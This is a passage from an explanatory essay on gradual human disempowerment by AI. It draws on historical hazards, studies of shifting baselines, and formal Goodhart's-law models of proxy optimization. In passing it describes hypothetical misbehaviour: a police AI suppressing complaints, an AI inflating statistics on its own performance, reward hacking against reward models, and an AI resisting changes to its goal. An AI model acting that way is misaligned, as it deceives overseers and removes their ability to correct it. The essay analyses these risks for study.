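Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to say that governments can regulate markets and public opinion can restrain governments. They answer that this kind of influence can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both politicians and public attitudes toward smoking.

Fixing one part of society can also put more weight on another, which has been called shifting the burden. Suppose AI-made entertainment and propaganda start to damage public debate. The government could regulate what people see, but that would give it more power over how citizens understand the world, including the government itself. Voters could instead take more direct control of the government, but then whoever shaped their opinions would have more control too.

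This explains how several sensible repairs could fail together, but it doesn't show that they will. Whether they do depends on how strongly one loss causes another. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in either the economy or politics causes a loss of half a point in the other. The extra losses shrink each round, and the total economic loss settles at 10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 13 points. If each point lost instead causes a loss of 1.1 points in the other system, the losses grow each round until people have no influence left.

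Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections exist but do not estimate their strength. Jedlička does not estimate the strength of strikes, protests and new laws either, and these could turn the second case into the first. The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because each describes forces the other mostly leaves out, and neither shows which forces are stronger.

### Can a slow failure lock in without power-seeking AI?

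Clarke gives historical examples of his five routes to lock-in: competition, lobbying, genuine disagreement, dependence, and resistance from the AI systems themselves. Climate change involved the first three. An electricity company that gave up fossil fuels on its own would have lost business to its rivals. Five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010, according to a 2020 count that Clarke cites. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were warming the planet until the 1990s.

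Farming is his example of competition and dependence. It may have made the average person's life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labor and a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger than hunter-gatherer groups and displaced them. After some generations the farmers could not go back to hunting and gathering, because there were too many of them to feed that way and they had lost many of the skills.

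To show how dependence would work today, Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse. He expects that people would pay for studies on modifying the grid and studies disputing the finding, but probably wouldn't turn the electricity off.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum went through the five routes and argued that none would cause a permanent catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI sought power:

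- Competition and disagreement make problems hard to fix, but there is no reason to expect them to get much worse over hundreds of years.
- Lobbying is a problem with the people who own the AI, which better-aligned systems would not solve.
- Dependence explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using bad AI. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximizing clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback without giving up recommendations.
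- Resistance from AI systems is itself a form of power-seeking.

Christiano largely agrees. The commenter's point about dependence is especially good, because people rarely have to choose between keeping a harmful technology as it is and abolishing it.

The argument is weaker against gradual disempowerment. Farming became impossible to give up even though wheat did not seek power. The commenter could answer that farmers could improve farming, and that their descendants eventually lived much better than hunter-gatherers. That is true, but the farmers kept control of their fields and had every reason to improve them. If AI systems serve companies or governments that no longer need most people, those institutions may be able to improve the systems but have little reason to do so for everyone's benefit. The commenter would call this a problem with human institutions, but it could still leave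 most people without influence.

### Adaptation as a race

People can adapt successfully and still be too late. They have to detect a problem, agree on what to do about it, and carry out the plan before the damage becomes irreversible:

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < time to lock-in

All of these times have to be counted from the same starting point. For example, in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production of CFCs by 1996.

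After the 1974 warning, people took 11 years to confirm the damage, 2 more to agree on a treaty and 9 more to carry out the main part of it. Later simulations suggested that without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. If that is the deadline, people used 22 of the 91 years they had.

Other hazards took much longer to control.

| Hazard | Early warning | Early US limit | Worldwide step | Years from warning to worldwide step |
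|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978: ban on most uses in spray cans | 1987: treaty signed | 13 |
| Tobacco | 1950 | 1971: ban on television and radio advertising | 2003: treaty adopted | 53 |
| Leaded gasoline | 1925 | 1973: first federal rules to reduce lead | 2021: last country stops selling it for cars | 96 |

The worldwide steps are not equivalent, since the tobacco treaty did not end smoking, which still kills millions of people a year. Slow detection was clearly not the main cause of delay for tobacco or lead. Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and public health experts warned about leaded gasoline in 1925, soon after workers died making the additive. Companies in both industries spent decades disputing the evidence. CFCs were easier to deal with because a few companies made most of them and could sell substitutes.

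In all three cases, a late recovery was also possible. Once drivers stopped burning leaded gasoline, for example, the amount of lead in people's blood fell. Unlike cigarettes, AI could take over the work of the officials who regulate it. A long delay could also weaken the people who have to respond, by taking away their skills, income or political influence. People might take a very long time to notice a slow decline, or never notice it.

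Whether people adapt in time also depends on how fast the damage happens. Clarke recalls Christiano saying that the future might be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the ozone layer had deteriorated 10 times faster, people would have had about 9 years to respond instead of 91. Faster damage is easier to see, so detection might also have taken a tenth of the time, or 1.1 years. With 2 years to agree and 9 to act, the response would still have taken about 12 years, which is too long. If the 9 years of action had also been cut in half, the response would have taken 7.6 years and succeeded.

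Clarke is unsure whether faster change would be better or worse overall. If change is too fast, the first serious warning may be the catastrophe itself, but if it is too slow, people may ignore the warnings. He leans toward thinking faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed.

AI could speed up the response by helping people find problems and draft agreements. Backlash could also give societies more time to adapt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes public backlash, accidents and regulation as forces that affect one another and could slow progress toward AI far beyond human ability. This is a stronger argument for adaptation than a general faith in human ingenuity, because protesters who can't solve a problem may still delay it long enough for someone else to solve it.

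### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people often act late. When a technology is new, they could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, workers have trained for it and other systems depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Cars are a familiar example. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets around trams at little cost, but nobody could have described what a century of suburbs, traffic and exhaust would be like. Jedlička makes the same point about fossil fuels and combustion engines, whose effect on the climate became clear only after societies depended on them.

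Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could easily correct and to keep their options open while they learned, rather than try to predict better. A tax office following this advice might let AI handle most returns but keep enough trained clerks to take over if the AI failed. It could also keep its records in a format that a rival supplier's system could read.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments build resilience, the ability to absorb unexpected harm and recover from it. A follow-up to their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, contrasts resilience, which distributes defenses across society, with a ban on the spread of dangerous AI, which depends on a single chokepoint.

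The strongest reply in defense of the slow-failure stories is that both approaches cost money. The tax office can probably afford its spare clerks, because it has no competitors. A company that keeps employees it rarely needs may lose customers to one that doesn't. Regulators could require every company in an industry to keep a reserve, as they require banks to hold capital, but they would have to do so before the need was obvious.

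### If there is only a year

Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades, whereas Christiano suggested that a takeover might come within about a year of people losing the ability to steer society. Christiano wrote that if AI has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

None of the responses in the table came close to that speed, but societies can sometimes act within a year. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. But people could see the disease killing their neighbors, and researchers had spent decades on the methods behind the vaccine. In Part I of Christiano's story, the visible signs look good, so a rapid response is much harder to imagine.

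Christiano's year also starts after things have gone badly wrong. AI might cause smaller problems for years before that, and people could use those years to prepare. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of this preparation until later, when people will understand the problem better and have stronger AI to help. That is reasonable if the decline takes thirty years, but if the decisive period lasts one year, people would need to have the plans, trained staff and legal powers ready before it began.

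The ozone treaties show how much preparation can help. In March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, governments signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer. The convention did not limit CFCs, but it gave negotiators a framework, and they agreed on limits two years later.

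## Whether people notice a slow decline

Nobody could see or feel the hole in the ozone layer. British scientists found it because they had been measuring ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s. For most slow changes, people have no such record and can compare the present only with their memories.

The slow-failure stories are most plausible if those memories are poor. People who noticed each small loss of influence could object while they still had the power to reverse it, and Jedlička expects that they would. Ecologists and psychologists have studied how well people notice gradual change, but mostly in wildlife, weather and other people's manners, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

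### Shifting baselines

*Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995) named the best-known form of the problem. Pauly argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Suppose stocks fall by 40% during each of three careers. Each scientist correctly reports a loss of 40%, but only about 22% of the original fish are left after the third career.

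Pauly wanted his colleagues to treat old stories as data. In one, a fisherman in the 1920s complained that bluefin tuna were getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where tuna later became rare. In The Solutions Journal, Pauly wrote that in society too, each generation judges later changes against the world it first became aware of.

Photographs can show a decline after people have forgotten how things used to be. *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* (Pauly, 2016) includes pictures of tourists posing with their catch in Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish are smaller in each later picture, but Pauly describes the people in the 1980s as "still happy and proud". Loren McClenachan, the ecologist who studied the photographs, estimated that the average weight of a trophy fish fell from about 20 kilograms in the 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

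### Creeping normality

The geographer Jared Diamond described a similar problem, which he called creeping normality, in his 2005 book *Collapse*. People come to accept a large change because it arrives in small steps. According to a SuperSummary study guide, his examples include global warming, which was hard to see for decades because temperatures varied widely from year to year.

Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to notice a slow change. Suppose a town warms by 0.02 °C a year, while its annual temperature varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. This year will be warmer than last year about 51% of the time, barely more often than chance. It will be warmer than the year three decades ago about 80% of the time. For ten-year averages whose midpoints are thirty years apart, the later one will be warmer more than 99% of the time. Even someone who remembered every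 year's temperature perfectly would need to know which years to compare to detect the trend.

Diamond's most famous example is Easter Island, whose people cut down nearly all their trees. He thought they might not have noticed the forest disappearing. Sketchplanations' *Who cut down the last tree* quotes him: "Gradually trees became fewer, smaller, and less important." By the time someone felled the last mature palm, few people would have remembered a forest.

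Easter Island is a shaky example of creeping normality. Diamond told the story in Discover in 1995, and the magazine later reported the case against it in *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*. Some archaeologists blame much of the deforestation on rats that ate the palm seeds, and they date the population collapse to the diseases and slave raids that followed European contact. Nobody recorded what the islanders thought about their trees, so the story illustrates creeping normality but isn't evidence for it.

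### Two kinds of forgetting

In 2009 the ecologist Sarah Papworth and her co-authors set out what researchers need in order to show that people have forgotten a decline. They must have independent records that the decline took place, and people's beliefs about it must differ in the way that forgetting would predict.

They distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what older people saw, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves. Suppose a village had 100 sparrows in 1980 and has 40 today. If a 70-year-old woman remembers about 100 and her grandson assumes there were always about 40, that is generational amnesia. If she instead believes, as he does, that there were always about 40, that is personal amnesia.

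Papworth and her co-authors looked for generational and personal amnesia among villagers in Yorkshire by comparing their beliefs about birds with survey records. A larger study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used online questionnaires about ten British bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), it found generational amnesia, but only a few people showed personal amnesia. Older people were more likely to know how far house sparrows and tree pipits had declined, and more likely to support protecting them.

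Professionals may be less prone to shifting baselines than other people. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience made no significant difference to how many birds they thought there were, had been or should be. Any effect revealed by a larger sample would probably be too small to matter much in practice, according to the study.

Generational amnesia takes decades, so it could help hide a decline like the one that came with farming, where the descendants of hunter-gatherers had never known another life. It would hide little in a ten-year transition, because nearly every adult would remember how things were before. To miss a decline that fast, people would have to forget their own experience, and the bird studies found much less of that than of generational amnesia.

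### The frog that jumps out

Writers who describe slow decline often compare people to a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils, but healthy frogs jump out. In a recent experiment, Brazilian researchers gradually heated 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container, and all 15 left at an average body temperature of about 36 °C. Eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died.

The boiling-frog legend comes from the nineteenth century. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog stayed in warming water if he had removed its brain, while an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. A few years later, other German experimenters reported that intact frogs did stay if the heating was slow enough. A forum comment, *Some people in the 19th century tested this*, points out that modern researchers have heated their frogs faster than that, so they have not ruled out an effect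 at very slow rates. Either result would be poor evidence about whether voters notice a slow decline.

### How quickly strange weather becomes ordinary

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examines what weather Americans consider unusual, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 12.8 million users between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that time of year in 1981–1990.

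People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But in counties that had had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about it. The extra posts about unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate was less precise and depended on limiting the sample to humid places. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

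Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped talking about extreme temperatures because they had adapted, for example by buying better coats or air conditioners. They used software to score the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect was still there after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers then applied the same moving baseline to climate projections with high emissions. In these projections, the United States becomes much hotter over the century, but an average of 26% of years would still seem cooler than normal.

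Moore and colleagues note that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than changes in average temperature. People may also stop mentioning a change that they still know about. A man who no longer posts about warm winters may be aware that they used to be colder. The study is strong evidence that public comment fades while harm continues, but weaker evidence that people forget.

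Even if people only stop commenting on a slow decline, complaints become a less reliable warning. In Christiano's example, the police AI suppresses complaints, but complaints could also fall without suppression if people get used to bad policing as they get used to bad weather.

### A lake that no longer freezes

How people receive information also affects what they notice. The psychologist Rachit Dubey and his colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where a student had learned from old newspapers and long-time residents how much skating on the local lake had declined.

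Participants saw a chart of winters in a fictional town. For some, it showed the average temperature of each winter, which rose gradually. For others, it showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account of the study, reports that both charts had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures.

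Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was a moderate 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time.

In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw the yes-or-no chart were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more about when it happened, although the data contained only a gradual trend. Dubey recommends such charts in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* because they show people that something that used to happen no longer does.

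A similar chart might help people notice a loss of influence to AI. Few readers would care that software now decides 65% of benefit claims, up from 62%, but they might care that their county no longer has an office where a person can overturn the software's decision. However, an event this clear may come late, after the staff who knew how to decide claims have left. A yes-or-no chart could also make a minor change look like a crisis, because people see sudden shifts in gradual data.

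### Declines that never happened

People can also be sure of a decline when the evidence shows none. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) draws on 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality was changing. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it was getting worse. Respondents were no more likely to say so in 2019 than in 1949. Surveys in 59 other countries gave almost the same result.

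The psychologists then looked at what people said about the present, using 107 questions about everyday morality that pollsters had put to roughly 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Each question had been repeated at least ten years later. If morality had been falling for decades, the answers should have worsened. They barely changed, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

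Defenders of shifting baselines can reply that if people's standards fall along with morality, their survey answers will stay the same. Someone in Los Angeles, for example, might have called the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, though it had grown enormously. Mastroianni and Gilbert answer that most of the questions were about specific acts, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in line during the past year. It is hard to see how the meaning of such a question could drift. People may flatter themselves when they answer, but they would have to flatter themselves more each decade to hide a decline.

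Laboratory games support the same conclusion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperation in these games rose from 1956 to 2017, yet most people Mastroianni and Gilbert asked believed it had fallen.

They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers today, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than their good ones. This would make the present look worse than it is and the past look better. The explanation predicts that people will not see the same decline among those they know. Consistent with this, people said that individual friends, relatives and colleagues had become kinder over 15 years.

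A further experiment fits both this finding and Pauly's, although his scientists thought too little of the past rather than too much. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 387 people to rate how kind and honest others were at various times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 5.13 for the year the respondent was born, and 5.14 for 20 years before that. People of all ages believed that the decline had started around the time they were born. They assumed that people had been about as kind and honest before then, so they would have missed a real decline in those earlier years.

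### When a category stretches

A problem can also seem to persist because people start counting milder cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, the researchers then reduced this share in steps to 6%, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

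They did this even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the most consistent students could win $10. The same happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students saw threats in neutral faces, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would have accepted before.

Critics of the slow-failure stories could use this result to argue that people overlook improvement. As societies deal with serious abuses by companies and governments, people may apply the same words to smaller ones and conclude that nothing has improved. But Levari and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, increasing the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became stricter about what counted as blue. If abuses became more common, people might likewise stop counting the mild ones and fail to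 notice the decline, as the slow-failure stories require.

The experiments were small, with 21 students in the first and 22 in the reversed one, and looking at dots for an hour is not much like living through decades of political change. Rarity also does not always have this effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to report one. An official who checks an AI system's decisions and hardly ever finds an error may therefore start to overlook errors rather than see ones that aren't there.

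### What public feeling can show

Christiano predicts a vague public sense that something is wrong. Most Americans had that sense about morality in nearly every survey for seventy years, so finding it in the 2030s would be very weak evidence about AI. Not finding it would also be weak evidence, because people may have become used to what they lost. Someone who counts unease as evidence of decline, and calm as evidence that people have forgotten, has made the claim impossible to disprove.

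Optimists would be wrong to use this research to dismiss complaints about AI as another illusion of decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert could call the perceived moral decline an illusion only because they had decades of survey answers to compare it with, and nobody has a comparable series on whether people can still influence the institutions around them.

### Which records to keep, and from when

Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), an announcement of Papworth's research, quotes one of the researchers as saying that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. For AI, monitoring should start before the systems do much of the work being monitored. A tax office that is about to automate its appeals should first record how many appeals its staff decide, how long they take and how often the taxpayer wins. Where AI already does the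 work, researchers would have to reconstruct the baseline from old case files and payrolls, preferably from before chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022.

The questions have to be specific and stay the same from year to year. A question like "Do ordinary people have enough say?" runs into the heavy-traffic problem. It is better to ask "In the past year, did you get an official to change a decision about you?", because a person can answer that without deciding what is normal. If an agency has to change a definition, it can use the old and new versions side by side for a few years, as meteorologists do when they replace a thermometer.

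Keeping the original material along with the totals also helps. McClenachan could measure the fish fifty years later because the photographs had survived. An agency could save a random sample of complete case files each year. Later, reviewers could judge old and new files mixed together in fixed proportions, without seeing the dates. This would stop them from applying one standard to 2025 and another to 2045, and guard against the stretching of concepts that Levari and colleagues found.

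The people who keep the records should not benefit from good results. Pauly reports that the world's fish catch had been declining since the late 1980s, but that China's inflated figures hid the decline for years. Police officers under CompStat similarly made crime figures look better than they were. An AI system that compiles statistics on its own performance would create the same conflict of interest, so an independent body should hold copies of the records that neither the system nor its operator can change.

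Memory is still useful as a check. An agency could ask clerks hired in 2015 and clerks hired in 2030 how often clerks normally overrule the software, then compare both answers with the files. If the newer clerks thought clerks had always overruled it this rarely, but the files showed that they once did so more often, that would be generational amnesia among the people whose job is to correct the system.

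## What formal models show about optimizing a measurable goal

A tax office's count of successful appeals is a useful record until managers' bonuses depend on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The slow-failure stories depend on the stronger claim that people who pursue a proxy hard enough end up worse off than if they had not pursued it at all. Several researchers have tried to prove when that happens.

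### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four effects that often go by the same name:

- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If true quality and measurement error are independent and follow normal curves of equal width, only half of a high scorer's lead over the average is real.
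- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- **Causal:** Someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for. A teacher who raises everyone's grades has not taught anybody anything.
- **Adversarial:** People with other aims exploit the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

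The regressional effect is unavoidable but fairly harmless, since a high scorer is still better on average than a low one. The police officers who misreported crimes under CompStat were an adversarial case, and so is Christiano's police AI. But we can't work out from these categories how much damage to expect.

### What happens to the values a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about the damage from optimizing an incomplete score. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources keep them from having as much as they like of everything. Each attribute has a minimum level. A designer gives an AI a score that counts only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world to raise that score as far as resources allow.

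Suppose the AI settles on a final state in which an omitted attribute is still above its floor. It could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes, so the state would not be final. Therefore, if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

This might still benefit people overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. First, no trade-off stays worthwhile forever. Whatever minimum people set for overall value, moving the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or take value below that minimum. In mathematical terms, the set of states that satisfy both limits is compact. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

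Under these conditions, the AI eventually pushes overall value below any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. The harm is therefore unlimited if the floor can be arbitrarily low. This is true whichever attributes the designer leaves out and whatever method the AI uses.

Their own example is much milder. A website's overall value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the AI maximizes revenue plus engagement quality, those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss stops there because pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources in this example.

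### Ten units of effort

A smaller example shows how value can collapse. Suppose a city has ten units of effort to divide between a measured good, *m*, such as answering emergency calls quickly, and an unmeasured good, *u*, such as treating residents fairly. Overall value is

V = ln *m* + ln *u*, where *m* + *u* = 10.

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before. It also makes value fall without limit as either good approaches zero.

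| Measured good, *m* | Unmeasured good, *u* | Overall value, V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

If the city starts with 2 units of *m* and 8 of *u*, an AI rewarded for *m* helps residents at first, as Christiano's police AI does when it begins by catching criminals. Value peaks when *m* and *u* are both 5. By the time *m* reaches 8, residents are no better off than at the start, although the official figure has quadrupled. The last step in the table raises *m* by 1% but lowers value more than the whole move from 5 to 9.9.

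The important result is that value keeps falling. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a value of −0.01 is not a threshold for disaster.

### Changing one assumption

Suppose a law now requires the city to spend at least 2 units on *u*. However clever the AI is, the worst it can do is an 8 to 2 split, worth 2.77, so the collapse no longer happens.

It also disappears if overall value is the sum of square roots instead of logarithms. An even split is then worth 4.47 and spending everything on *m* is worth 3.16, so the loss is serious but limited.

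Correcting the proxy also works, if people do it often enough. Suppose the AI starts from an even split and moves one unit a month toward whichever good its operators tell it to raise. Inspectors who check every two months find a 7 to 3 split, worth 3.04, and tell the AI to raise *u* for the next two months. If they check every four months, they find a 9 to 1 split, worth 2.20. If they check every five months, *u* has reached zero by the time they check.

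Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that updating the proxy is certain to help if the AI wastes no resources, each new proxy counts the attributes where extra resources would do people the most good, and the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. If the AI could waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

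They also show that an AI does no harm if it holds every omitted attribute constant. Suppose the city is using 2 units for *m* and 5 for *u*, with 3 unused. An AI that cannot change *u* can still increase *m* to 5, which raises value from 2.30 to 3.22.

These results support Christiano's critics as much as they support him. He expects people to correct the proxies for a while and then lose the ability to do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy requires an AI that does not stop people from changing its goal, but they don't prove whether a real AI would allow such changes.

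### *Against Proxy Optimization*

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that pursuing a proxy tends to end badly, but rejects the compactness condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in their theorem to show it.

Neth thinks the condition is too weak in one respect, because it can hold even when the proxy leaves people better off. Suppose people value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, equally. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone produces 4.25 of it and no beauty. That outcome is worse for people who started with 3 of each, but slightly better for people who started with 2 of each.

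In another respect, the condition is too strong. It rules out any view on which things can only get so bad, but optimizing a proxy can surely do harm even if there is such a limit.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when at least one attribute omitted from the proxy is above its floor today and every feasible world where that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, an AI that fully optimizes the proxy will leave people worse off than they are now. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If none of the papers had any significance, the department would be doing worse research than it does today, however many papers it published.

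Actual Balance is easier to accept than compactness, but it assumes much of what a skeptic would dispute. For example, someone who thinks great wealth could make up for losing political influence would deny that Actual Balance holds for influence.

Neth also offers a weaker condition, Minimal Balance, which requires only that the best possible world keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. The AI then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present. Suppose people in the city are using only six of their ten units, three on each good, and the law protects two units of *u*. The AI raises value from 2.20 to 2.77, but 3.22 was possible.

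All these results describe where optimization ends, not how long it takes to get there, so optimizing a proxy could improve people's lives for a century before it reached that point.

Neth also doubts the remedies. Choosing the right new proxy requires knowing how much each attribute matters at the moment, but people use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure. A more modest plan, stopping whenever things get worse, requires people to notice the decline and know that the AI caused it.

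### When large errors are common

A proxy can also fail because it measures the right thing inaccurately. In models of this failure, the score is the true value plus an error, and optimizing means keeping only the options with the highest scores. The result depends heavily on how common very large errors are.

People's heights have a light-tailed distribution, so extreme values are very rare, while wealth is heavy-tailed. If a hundred people have an unusually large total height, many of them are probably a bit tall, but if their total wealth is enormous, one of them is probably a billionaire. Similarly, a very high score usually reflects some real merit when errors are light-tailed, but it may reflect one huge error when they are heavy-tailed.

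El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases:

| True value | Error | Effect of choosing ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal (light tail) | True value keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential (lighter than a power law) | True value rises, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law (heavy tail) | True value rises, then falls back to the average for all options |
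| No lower limit | Heavy tail, heaviest for the worst options | True value can fall without limit |

They also give rough limits on selection when errors are heavy-tailed. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. An AI that tries a million strategies and keeps the highest-scoring one is far more selective than that, which is why Christiano's point about machine learning searching through so many strategies matters.

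El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrated the danger with a simulated recommendation system. They tested 100,000 settings on a model of a user that underestimated how much the recommendations would change the user's tastes. The test scores correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the setting with the best test score had a true score of only 986, while the best available setting would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the size of the underestimate themselves, and they don't consider the result compelling evidence about real systems.

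*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a common way of training chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will like, then train the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can increase the chatbot's usefulness without limit.

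"Catastrophic" is a strong word for training that achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that their scores were broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but they warn that future reward models may differ and that real errors are probably related to usefulness.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that the relationship between error and true value can reverse the usual rule that heavier tails are worse. In one of their cases, large errors go with low true value. When the score passes a high threshold *t*, the average true value is roughly 1/*t*^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, that is about one ten-thousandth if *b* is 3 and one millionth if *b* is 4, so the lighter tail is worse.

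In policing, the worst departments may well have the largest errors in their crime figures, because they have the most to hide. If so, choosing departments by those figures could be worse than choosing at random. Nobody has measured the errors in enough institutions to know how common this is.

### From the theorem to a real city

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers one AI that pursues a fixed score as far as it can within a fixed limit. The resulting harm does not depend on the AI collecting an agency rent, meaning a benefit it keeps for itself. Real cities also have courts, newspapers and rival politicians, and few organizations pursue any goal as far as they can.

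The fixed limit matters most for optimists, because AI may create new resources. Suppose the city has 1,000 units instead of ten, and the share going to *u* falls from half to 1%. Then *u* still gets 10 units, twice as many as before, and overall value rises from 3.22 to 9.20. Growth does not prevent the eventual harm if the AI keeps cutting *u* until it reaches zero, but it can hide or more than offset the harm for a long time.

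A model's result sometimes follows almost entirely from one assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models human economic power as people's share of all income from labor. Its wage equation makes human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so human economic power declines too. Someone who expects new jobs to keep wages up would accept the algebra but dispute the wage equation.

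### Simulated societies

Other researchers simulate societies with many AI agents. Institutions play a larger part in these models, but the researchers still have to decide what those institutions are.

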